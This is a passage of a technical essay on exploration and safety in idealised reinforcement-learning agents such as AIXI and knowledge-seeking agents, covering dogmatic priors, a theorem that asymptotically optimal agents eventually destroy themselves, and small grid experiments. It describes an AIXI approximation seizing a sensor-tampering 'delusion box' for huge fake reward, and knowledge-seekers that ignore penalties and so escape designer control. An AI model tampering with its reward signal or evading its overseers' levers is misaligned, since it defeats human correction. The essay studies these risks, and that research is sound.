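Because AIXI values information only for the reward it makes possible, it will sometimes decline a safe answer. Suppose the door has a window that shows for certain what is behind it. Looking takes one step, on which the agent earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. After looking, AIXI enters if the room is safe and otherwise stays outside, so this plan is worth

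$$0.9\,\big[(1-p)\times 1+p\times 0.5\big]=0.9-0.45p$$

At $p=0.5$ the plan is worth 0.675, compared with 0.5 for either entering or waiting without the information. AIXI looks through the window if $p$ is between about 0.18 and 0.89. At $p=0.15$ it enters without looking, accepting a 15 per cent chance of permanent ruin to save one step. At $p=0.95$ it stays outside and doesn't look, even though looking is safe. If the safe room gave a reward of 0.5, the same as staying outside, AIXI would never give up a reward to look, because no answer could lead it to a higher reward. A knowledge-seeker with nothing else to learn would want the answer in all of these cases.

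*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Orseau and Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI's exploration in these terms and adds that once AIXI has "sufficient certainty about the environment, it naturally stops exploring". The report contrasts this with agents that receive a bonus for novelty or for high-entropy observations. Shannon-KSA is an agent of this second kind. KL-KSA falls between AIXI and such agents, since it stops seeking noise but still pursues questions whose answers have no practical use.

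"Sufficient certainty" can be misleading, because AIXI needs only enough certainty to decide what to do. At $p=0.6$, it has already stopped exploring, though it still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the door, almost the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

### How one late failure can end exploration

The door is a single dangerous test, but AIXI can also give up on a harmless test that it could repeat any number of times. Leike warns against thinking of the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation, because it does explore when it expects exploring to increase its reward. It doesn't explore everything, though, and an example by Cohen and colleagues shows it exploring and then stopping.

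The agent has two actions. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step onward, or it pays 0 forever. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never pays, and divides the other half among the possible starting steps:

$$w(\nu_\infty)=\frac12,\qquad w(\nu_i)=\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}\quad\text{for } i=0,1,2,\dots$$

The discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, the agent believes with probability 1/4 that action 1 already pays. If it tries action 1 and succeeds, it can collect 1 forever. If it fails, it loses one reward and can go back to action 0, which leaves it with a value of $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$. One try at the start is therefore worth

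$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875$$

Never trying is worth 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The failure refutes every hypothesis on which action 1 would have started paying by then. The hypotheses with later starting steps had a combined prior weight of only 1/204, against 1/2 for the hypothesis that action 1 never pays. After updating, the agent's belief in the unrewarding hypothesis is

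$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/204}=\frac{102}{103}$$

Even if all the remaining hypotheses paid off fully on the next try, trying again would be worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to action 0. Because action 0 gives the same reward under every hypothesis, the agent's beliefs never change again and it never makes another attempt.

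The reward maximizer never tries action 1 again after a failure at step 8 or later, not just at step 100. A failure at step $T$ leaves a probability of $1/(T+3)$ that action 1 will ever yield a reward, and another try can be worthwhile only if this probability is above 1/11. KL-KSA would keep trying action 1, because it learns nothing from action 0 and always remains somewhat uncertain about action 1.

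A more patient agent would also persist for longer. With a discount factor of 0.999, one lost reward matters so little that only a failure at step 998 or later would make the agent stop testing for good. But patience helps only with harmless tests, because it makes a single lost reward less important, while the loss from entering a trap lasts as long as the gain from entering a safe room.

### Orseau's negative result

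Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible value would go to zero in every computable environment. Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that he showed no Bayesian agent with a static prior can meet this standard in the class of all computable environments. A static prior is one that the agent fixes at the start and changes only by Bayes' rule. The key step in Orseau's proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against exploitation in a principled way.

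The two-action example shows why it matters that the agent stops trying action 1. Suppose its last try is at step 100, but the action would start giving a reward of 1 at step 150. The agent never discovers this, and from step 150 on it receives 0.5 when it could receive 1, so its average shortfall approaches 0.5 instead of zero. Whenever the agent last tries action 1, there are environments in which the higher reward starts later, and the agent cannot distinguish them from the one in which it never starts.

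This is not obviously a fault. Suppose a hundred AIXIs each face a door with a true 60 per cent chance of a trap. If they all refuse to enter, they earn an average of 0.5 per step, and if they all enter, they earn 0.4. But about forty of the doors lead to a safe room, and an agent that refuses one of those earns 0.5 less per step than it could. Refusing is therefore best on average, but it makes the agent fail to be asymptotically optimal in the worlds where the door is safe. Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI's decision to stop exploring when the risk is not worth it "seems like reasonable behavior".

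### A prior that threatens hell

How reasonable it is to stop depends on the agent's beliefs, and AIXI's early beliefs come mostly from its prior. The universal prior depends on the universal Turing machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure program length. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing the machine changes the bound on its prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

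Their central construction is the "dogmatic prior". One starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always stay in the corner", and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. One then defines an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where it receives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture gives most of its weight to this environment:

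$$\xi'=\frac12\,\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture $\xi'$ is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees. No observation can favour one over the other, so the agent's belief in $\nu$ stays at its starting value of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 99 per cent. Disobeying leads to a reward of 0 if $\nu$ is true and to a value of at most 1 if it is not, so it is worth at most

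$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\approx 0.0099$$

The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects $\pi$ to yield more than 0.01, so it rebels only when it has almost nothing to lose.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI receives a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3, less than it would get by guessing at random. A dogmatic prior can likewise keep AIXI on an inferior arm of a slot machine or in any loop that yields some reward.

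Aslanides ran a version of this experiment on a grid of tiles. His agent believed that the tiles next to its starting corner were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The agent stayed there for the whole simulation, although the grid contained no traps.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* describes an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" for fear of hell. Punishing the agent for obeying this fear could free it, but how severe the punishment must be depends on $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the commenter notes, it may be impossible to keep the agent's reward low enough, because an occasional accident, such as a cosmic ray, could still give it some.

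Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine behind this prior unnatural, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would choose it, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. The obvious test is to count the extra bits each machine needs to run the other's programs, and this doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine and of the policy, so it is modest for a simple policy such as "stay". A milder form of the problem can arise even without an unusual prior. An AIXI that thinks a safe door has a 51 per cent chance of hiding a trap will stay outside for as long as an agent that is 99 per cent sure.

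The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, which switches between AIXI and a knowledge-seeker. They warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous.

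### A prior that promises heaven

A bad prior can also make AIXI reckless. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 in a universal mixture, so any policy that starts with the action leading to heaven scores above 0.999, and any other policy scores below 0.001. They use this to show that measures of intelligence based on a universal prior depend on the choice of prior, but an agent could equally have this mixture as its own prior.

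Suppose AIXI is 99.9 per cent sure that heaven lies behind the door, but the trap is really there. Entering seems worth 0.999, so the agent will give up a safe reward of 0.99 per step to go in. Unlike the dogma about hell, this belief is refuted when the agent acts on it, but the first percept that shows it is false comes from behind the door, when the agent can no longer get out. If the action had been harmless, the agent would have lost only a few rewards before learning that its belief was false.

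In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one participant proposed a training phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it disobey, so that it can see that no hell follows. Another replied that the agent might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training phase could safely refute that belief. The same commenter described two theories of physics that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would distinguish them but destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether to run it depends on how likely the first theory is, so no fixed rate of exploration could be right for every prior.

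Together, the two constructions show that AIXI's caution comes from its prior and experience, not from its design. A well-chosen prior would make it explore sensibly, but nobody has shown how to identify one.

### What does a bad prior do to a knowledge-seeker?

Leike and Hutter proved their theorem for reward maximizers, so the following point about knowledge-seekers is an inference from the definitions. A dogma such as "disobedience leads to hell" is a hypothesis about the world, and testing it would give a knowledge-seeker information.

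KL-KSA with the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 99 per cent sure that any disobedience leads to an endless, uninformative trap. Disobeying once would show whether the dogma is true, which is worth about 0.08 bits, and would let the agent learn more if the dogma is false. With a discount factor of 0.9, disobeying beats permanent obedience once the discounted information available from obeying falls below about 0.08 bits. This happens quickly if the dogma prescribes sitting in a corner with an unchanging view, and later, but still eventually, if it prescribes a varied life.

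On Aslanides's grid, a knowledge-seeking agent would leave the corner and discover that the traps were imaginary. It would also leave if the traps were real, because believing in them can't deter it forever, whether or not the belief is true.

The prior can still delay the test for a very long time. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to the door being safe, opening it is worth about $3\times10^{-8}$ bits, and a universal agent has many other uncertainties that are worth more to resolve. A false promise of knowledge is also as dangerous to a knowledge-seeker as a false promise of reward is to AIXI, because the agent that risked the door early for a 12-bit chart would do the same for a chart that did not exist.

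One of Leike and Hutter's bad priors would make both agents indifferent between all policies. Their "indifference prior" applies to agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. In the simplest case the agent has two actions, and it believes that a hidden string of $m$ random bits, one per step, determines whether the environment receives the action it chose or the other one. Whichever action the agent picks, the environment is equally likely to receive either, so every policy has the same expected reward. Every policy also has the same expected information gain, because the bits are independent and the agent can't use what it learns about one swap to predict the next. A knowledge-seeker with this prior would have no reason to prefer opening the door to leaving it shut, and its choice would depend on how it breaks ties. The prior is highly artificial, since it requires a machine on which every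 program is longer than $m$ bits.

### The two agents side by side

The table compares AIXI with a discounting KL-KSA when the trap is visible from inside and neither agent can learn about the door without opening it.

| | AIXI | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|
| What it loses by dying | Future reward, which can continue forever and often grows as the agent improves | Future information, which tends to run out as the agent learns |
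| When it opens the door | At once if entering promises more reward than staying out, otherwise not while its prospects stay the same | After the safer and more informative options, at any risk short of certainty |
| When it stops exploring | When the expected extra reward no longer covers the cost, even if it is still very uncertain | When it expects to learn nothing more from any action |
| False belief that the door is fatal | Can keep it out forever | Delays the test, possibly for a very long time |
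| False belief that the door is safe and leads to something it values | Can lead it into the trap | Can lead it into the trap |

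## Must an agent that learns to act well in every environment destroy itself?

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it can avoid a dangerous action forever. Cohen and colleagues studied reward-seeking agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or run out of opportunities to be destroyed. The proof gives no deadline for this, and it does not directly cover agents that seek only knowledge.

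### What the theorems cover

In this setting, an event is any condition on the agent's whole infinite history, such as "the agent falls off the cliff at some point". An event is accessible infinitely often if good opportunities to cause it keep recurring. More precisely, a kind of situation that a program could recognize from the history must recur forever, and there must be a computable plan, a number of steps $k$ and a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps from any such situation causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

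By the theorem, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, it is certain with probability 1 that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's steps.

Suppose the agent can reach a cliff on every tenth step. Both theorems then apply, and either kind of agent eventually goes over. If it can reach the cliff only on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it gets 1,000 opportunities in the first million steps, and the fraction of steps that offer one shrinks toward zero. Only the strong theorem applies in this case. With geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent can neglect such rare opportunities because they hardly affect its average.

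Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, but they point out that an agent might have a copy running elsewhere when the original stops receiving anything. For sceptics, they offer a definition that treats the reader's brain as a probability distribution over answers. The agent counts as destroyed once that brain, shown the history, would say so with a probability above 0.9. The theorem also applies to damage the agent does to other things. If it keeps getting chances to burn down a library, it will either do so or lose the ability to.

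### Destroyed or incapacitated

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" calls the alternative to destruction "incapacitation" because the power to destroy oneself usually comes with other powers. It gives the example of a pen, which mental hospitals recognize as a means of self-harm. An advanced agent that can no longer find any way to come to harm has probably lost most of its ability to act. The paper acknowledges that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

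Incapacitation can also be milder than it sounds. If someone puts a permanent fence along the cliff, the fall becomes inaccessible and the agent has lost very little. The fixed $\varepsilon$ matters too. Suppose that the first jump from a ledge kills with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on. An agent that keeps jumping forever survives every jump with probability

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-n}\right)\approx 0.29$$

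Its death then counts as inaccessible, even though every jump carries some risk. The theorem therefore implies that the agent will die only if a risk of death above some fixed level stays within its reach. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out this condition when he summarizes the result as "essentially it will die". The condition seems likely to hold for an agent with a physical body as long as it can move freely.

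### Why the agent has to try everything

The main step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose that an agent earns 0.6 per step and can press a red button. Each press brings no benefit and has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent has pressed the button seven times and never presses it again.

A copy of this environment could behave identically until the eighth press and then pay a reward of 1 forever. Since the agent never presses again, it receives the same percepts and acts the same way in both environments. In the copy, one more press would always raise its value from 0.6 to 1, so the gap stays at 0.4 instead of approaching zero. The copy is computable, so it belongs to the class, and the agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must press an eighth time, and the same reasoning with later copies forces a ninth press,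 a tenth and so on without end.

Acting at random doesn't solve the problem. Always keeping some small chance of pressing would raise the agent's value in the copy, but along a history in which the agent never presses again, its chance of ever doing so must approach zero, so the gap returns.

The general lemma covers any computable plan, any recognizable situation that recurs forever and any number of steps $m$. A strongly optimal agent infinitely often carries out the plan for $m$ steps in a row from that situation. The proof for longer plans adds one step at a time. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the copy's endless reward, so it must sometimes take that step as well.

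The theorem then follows quickly. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some plan causes it with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, and the agent carries out that plan again and again. The probability of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which goes to zero. With the red button it is 37 per cent after 100 presses and 0.7 per cent after 500.

This argument does not depend on how probable the agent considers the copy. AIXI would weigh the 1 per cent risk against the probability that the next press leads to endless reward, and if that probability were one in a billion, it would not press the button. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot decide this way, because falling short in even one environment in the class breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that environment is.

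### The No Heaven assumption

The gap in the argument exists only if the agent's value in the true environment stays below 1. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that no course of action there has a value approaching the maximum:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

They call this the No Heaven assumption. Without it, an agent already receiving nearly 1 at every step could ignore the red button without losing anything, since its rewards in the copy would be no better. The assumption still allows a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, an environment that gives 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth satisfies the assumption for a patient agent, because the agent's value stays near 0.9.

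This suggests that an agent could avoid destroying itself if its designers decided to give it nearly maximal rewards forever and built it to recognize that decision. It could then stop exploring, but according to the paper, this would basically freeze its policy.

The known asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, satisfy the lemma even if the true environment contains a heaven. BayesExp and Inq probably do so because they explore whenever there is enough to learn, however good their current rewards are.

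### How exploration can fade and never end

A strongly optimal agent has to keep trying bad plans forever while its value approaches the best possible. It can do both if it explores at random with a shrinking probability. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore, on average, about 14 times in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion. This average grows without limit even though the chance of exploring at each step goes to zero. A deterministic agent can't do this, because its value drops every time it is certain to take a bad action next. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

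In the same example, the agent is certain to die eventually, but its death may come too late for anyone to care about. If each exploration carries a 1 per cent risk of death, the agent has an 87 per cent chance of surviving its first million steps and about a 50 per cent chance of surviving $10^{30}$ steps.

But exploring blindly at this rate is not enough for optimality. If an opportunity arises only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's chances of exploring on those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1, so on average the agent tries the opportunity only once in its life. Cohen and colleagues note that even if the chance of exploring declines more slowly, the agent can miss events that are rarer still. BayesExp and Inq avoid this problem by exploring as KL-KSA does, choosing the actions they expect to learn the most from.

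BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, explores in bursts. It normally maximizes expected reward, but when the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, it switches to the knowledge-seeker's policy for about the length of its effective horizon. The threshold falls over time, so even small uncertainties eventually trigger a burst. The bursts can continue forever on a finite supply of information if they yield less and less. For example, bursts that yield 1 bit, 1/2 bit, 1/4 bit and so on use only 2 bits in total. BayesExp is only weakly optimal. Its value can fall during each burst, but the bursts become rare enough for its average value to recover.

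Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", explores without committing itself. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each being the $m$-step policy with the largest expected information gain $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a limit that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It draws again at every step, so it finishes an $m$-step expedition with probability $\rho^m$ unless other choices happen to coincide with the same actions. For a three-step expedition the limit on $\rho$ is 1/36, which makes the chance of finishing at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues explain that if Inq always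 saw long expeditions through, its value would plummet infinitely often.

Their proof also shows how Inq's fading curiosity is consistent with the lemma. A prior with finite entropy limits how much the agent can learn, and from this they derive that the sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all steps is finite. So $\rho$ must go to zero, but the sum of $\rho^m$, which is the expected number of completed expeditions, can still be infinite. For one-step expeditions, $\rho=1/t$ would satisfy both conditions, because the squares sum to about 1.64 while the probabilities sum to infinity.

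The guarantee for Inq requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not become ever more farsighted with age. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all of them, whatever its horizon. Therefore, no program that anyone could run fully meets the strong theorem's premise. The argument applies to a real agent only if the agent has the same guarantee for some smaller class of environments that contains the copies with endless reward.

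### An agent that never stops exploring at random

The lemma applies more directly to AIQI, the universal agent introduced in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). AIQI predicts the future reward from each action without first modelling the environment. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually stays within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards that its own behaviour produces. This is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap to vanish, so the destruction theorem does not apply as it stands. The copy argument would still work if AIQI's value in the true environment stayed more than $\varepsilon$ below 1.

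The argument isn't needed for AIQI, because it takes a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$ at every step. Kim and Lee prove their guarantee for $\tau$ up to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, that is one step in a thousand. If AIQI always has four actions and one of them is fatal, random exploration alone kills it after 4,000 steps on average. If death requires three particular actions in a row, each attempt has about a 1 in 64 billion chance of producing them at random. In both cases, if death remains accessible infinitely often, AIQI eventually dies with probability 1, whether or not there is a heaven. Kim and Lee do not draw this conclusion, but they do suggest giving AIQI a more sophisticated kind of exploration, such as that of a knowledge-seeking agent.

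### Why care about worlds where physics changes tomorrow?

The copies in the proof are absurd worlds where the laws of nature hold until the agent presses a button for the eighth time, after which it receives endless reward. One could object that an agent doesn't need to perform well in such worlds. The proof would fail if the class excluded them, because an agent that knew the button was either useless and dangerous or immediately rewarding could find out which with a few presses, then leave it alone if no reward came.

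Cohen and colleagues reply that they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which does not consist of a limited number of states that the agent can fully observe. If they had proved the result only for such simple worlds, people might expect the problem to disappear as AI improves, just as they might expect self-driving cars to stop crashing. They think the general result shows that the problem is fundamental for any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment".

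The copies are also hard to exclude. A program for the copy needs only the program for the true environment, a description of the button and the number eight, so a preference for simple hypotheses lowers the copy's weight but does not remove it. To remove it, a designer would have to rule out all sudden changes. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) argue in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that open-mindedness is "key to safety", because an agent with an open-minded prior can never be sure that an unprecedented event won't bring the lowest possible reward from then on. A designer who ruled out sudden changes to lasting high reward as absurd would probably have to rule out sudden changes to lasting low reward too, and the agent would lose this reason for caution.

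Their reply supports considering a large class of hypotheses more than it supports demanding success in every one. AIXI considers the absurd worlds but gives them little weight, so it can refuse to press the button. Cohen and colleagues agree that the demand is the problem, and they present their theorem as a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

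Weakening the standard is hard because asymptotic optimality already disregards the agent's past mistakes. Low regret, a common goal in reinforcement learning, requires that the agent lose little compared with following the best policy from the start. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps if there are any. Leike derives low regret from a form of asymptotic optimality only by assuming an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

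### Does the result reach a pure knowledge-seeker?

The theorem does not cover a pure knowledge-seeker, because to such an agent an endless reward of 1 is just a predictable percept. Orseau proved "strong asymptotic optimality" for his 2011 agent, but the theorem still does not apply to it, because that optimality concerns the agent's own utility rather than reward.

No version of the theorem for knowledge-seekers appears to have been published. A proof would need something other than reward to make the agent return to an action it has neglected. Endless knowledge can't do this, because a prior with finite entropy limits how much the agent can learn. But a single surprise may be enough, as the following sketch suggests. The sketch is an inference from the definitions, not an established theorem.

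Take a KL-KSA with geometric discounting and a finite-entropy prior over all computable environments in which a percept always arrives. Suppose that it presses the red button seven times and never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Let $\nu$ be a copy of the true environment $\mu$ in which the eighth press produces a percept that is unlikely under $\mu$. Until that press, the two assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so no evidence can favour either one:

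$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{<t})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)}$$

The agent's belief in $\mu$ never approaches zero, so its belief in $\nu$ doesn't either. $\mu$ and $\nu$ predict different results for the next press, and the agent's mixture can't match both predictions, so the expected information gain from pressing stays above some fixed amount. But the total information such an agent expects to gain in the future must go to zero with probability 1. This is a contradiction, so the agent must press again, and the same reasoning applies to every later press. The rest of the original proof then holds without the No Heaven assumption.

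A full proof would have to deal with silent death, in which no percept arrives, and with the plain universal prior, whose entropy is infinite. The sketch also depends on how KL-KSA measures knowledge. Shannon-KSA keeps seeking noise, so a noisy television might keep it from ever pressing the button and dying.

This is all consistent with the finding of Orseau and colleagues that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. As with the open shaft, the agent has reason to stay out when all its hypotheses agree about the trap. They can agree in a small class, but not in the class of all computable environments, which always includes a copy of the environment in which the next jump leads somewhere new. There, KL-KSA can only put off the jump, as it does with the fatal door.

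The same copies affect the other main result of Orseau and colleagues, that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. If the agent never pressed the red button, the copy would keep its forecast for the next press wrong by a fixed amount. When the opportunity to take an action keeps recurring, the agent's forecasts can become accurate only if it keeps taking that action from time to time.

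## What have experiments with curious agents shown about danger?

Experiments support parts of the theory in small worlds, but they provide little evidence about its main prediction, that a knowledge-seeker will eventually enter a possibly fatal state. Aslanides measured how pure knowledge-seekers explore on grids without traps. Cohen and colleagues used a grid full of traps, but the agents they tested sought reward as well as information. The largest experiments with curious neural networks used video games that restart after each death, so the agents lost only time when they died.

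### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

In 2013 Orseau and colleagues reported "a variety of toy experiments" in which KL-KSA "behaves according to expectation". More detailed evidence comes from AIXIjs, a program that Aslanides wrote to run approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser.

His standard world is a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. Until it gives points, it looks like an empty tile. The knowledge-seekers get no utility from the points, but they learn where the dispenser is when they receive them.

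No computer can run the ideal agents, so AIXIjs simplifies their beliefs and their planning. In the smaller of its two models, the agent knows the layout of the maze and only has to locate the dispenser, which leaves 100 hypotheses, one for each tile. In the larger model, it is uncertain about the contents of each tile separately. The agent plans by sampling 600 possible futures at each step, and it looks only six steps ahead.

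With the discount factor of 0.99 that Aslanides used, those six steps carry about 6 per cent of the weight of the whole future. This limits what we can learn about danger from such agents. If an agent could learn one bit per step forever, an ideal planner would count death as a loss of 100 bits, while a six-step planner would count it as a loss of fewer than six. The six-step planner would therefore take risks that an ideal planner with the same utility function would put off.

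The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each knowledge-seeker visited in 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

In the smaller model, KL-KSA has nothing left to learn once it has found the dispenser. Every action then has zero value, so the agent is indifferent between them, as the theory predicts. Because AIXIjs breaks ties at random, the agent wanders aimlessly. This did no harm in a maze without traps, but the agent would eventually have wandered into any known trap within reach. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA instead stayed on the dispenser, because its irregular rewards were the only noise left in the maze.

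The gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA in the larger model may come from the planner rather than from what the agents value. The planner requires a maximum utility for any percept, but Shannon utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose one arbitrarily. They warn that this makes planning unreliable for Shannon-KSA.

In Aslanides's noisy-tile demonstration, a tile next to the starting position produced uniformly random percepts. He made the set of possible percepts so large that each was less likely than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stayed at the tile, while KL-KSA explored the maze as usual. According to Aslanides, watching the tile could not change KL-KSA's beliefs, which implies that the agent already knew the tile was random. A universal agent would first have to learn this, so the demonstration shows how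 KL-KSA treats known noise but not how long it takes to recognize noise.

Rewards didn't distract KL-KSA either. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. An agent that ignores 100 points would also ignore a penalty, so a designer could not keep it off a dangerous tile by deducting points.

One result suggests that small differences between the agents may not mean much. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI, even though only the AIXI approximation was designed to maximize reward. Aslanides gave AIXI's planner more than three times as many samples and got a similar result, which he did not explain. His use of the same maze for every run may partly explain it. A Bayes-optimal agent does best on average over all the mazes it considers possible, but another agent can still do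 better in a particular maze.

AIXIjs also includes a tile that works much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent that steps on it can alter its own sensors so that every percept shows a reward of about $10^{16}$. The approximate AIXI agent searched for the dispenser until this tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else. The demonstration confirms Ring and Orseau's argument about reward-maximizers, but it does not test their claim that a knowledge-seeker would have no lasting use for such a device.

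### A grid with real traps

Cohen and colleagues used AIXIjs to build a world in which mistakes were permanent. Each cell of a 10 by 10 grid held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents again planned six steps ahead, this time with 1,200 samples. The published results average 20 runs with a single random seed, although Cohen and colleagues found similar results with several other seeds.

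In experiments, three asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, all explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor, did better than any of them. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The mentored agent also earned more reward than its mentor, and it handed over control on only 6.7% ± 2.5% of its steps.

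A simple calculation shows that the desire for reward alone would not have led the agents into danger. They began by considering four contents equally likely for each cell: nothing, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unvisited cell thus seemed to have a 25 per cent chance of costing 30 points per step forever. Even if every other cell held a dispenser, entering would be worthwhile only at a risk below

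$$\frac{0.75}{30.75}\approx 2.4\%$$

A reward-maximizer that planned exactly would therefore have stayed still, assuming there was no penalty for doing so. BayesExp and Inq moved because they also explore for information. A Thompson-sampling agent picks a possible grid at random and walks through any cell that is safe in that grid.

The theorem puts no limit on how long ruin takes, but in this experiment it came soon. An agent that ignored the danger would have about a 41 per cent chance of crossing four unknown cells of this grid safely, and about a 1 per cent chance of crossing twenty. These figures depend entirely on how densely the experimenters placed the traps, so they cannot be used to estimate how long a curious agent would last in a world with fewer dangers.

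The agents on the grid died because they entered cells they had never visited, a simpler reason than the one in the proof. Their model described only what each cell contained, so they could not represent a hypothesis like the red button whose eighth press brings endless reward. Unlike the agents in the theorem, an agent that had safely seen the whole grid would have had almost nothing left to explore.

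Cohen and colleagues did not test a pure knowledge-seeker on this grid, but the definitions suggest that it would have little reason to delay entering cells that might hold traps. It could see nearby walls from a safe distance, but it could learn whether a cell held a trap only by entering it, and it would soon run out of safe facts to collect. If each new cell had an independent one-in-five chance of being a trap, KL-KSA would enter four safe cells on average before its first trap. A better test of the theory would add plenty of safe information elsewhere and measure how long the agent put off entering the dangerous cells.

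### Curious agents in video games

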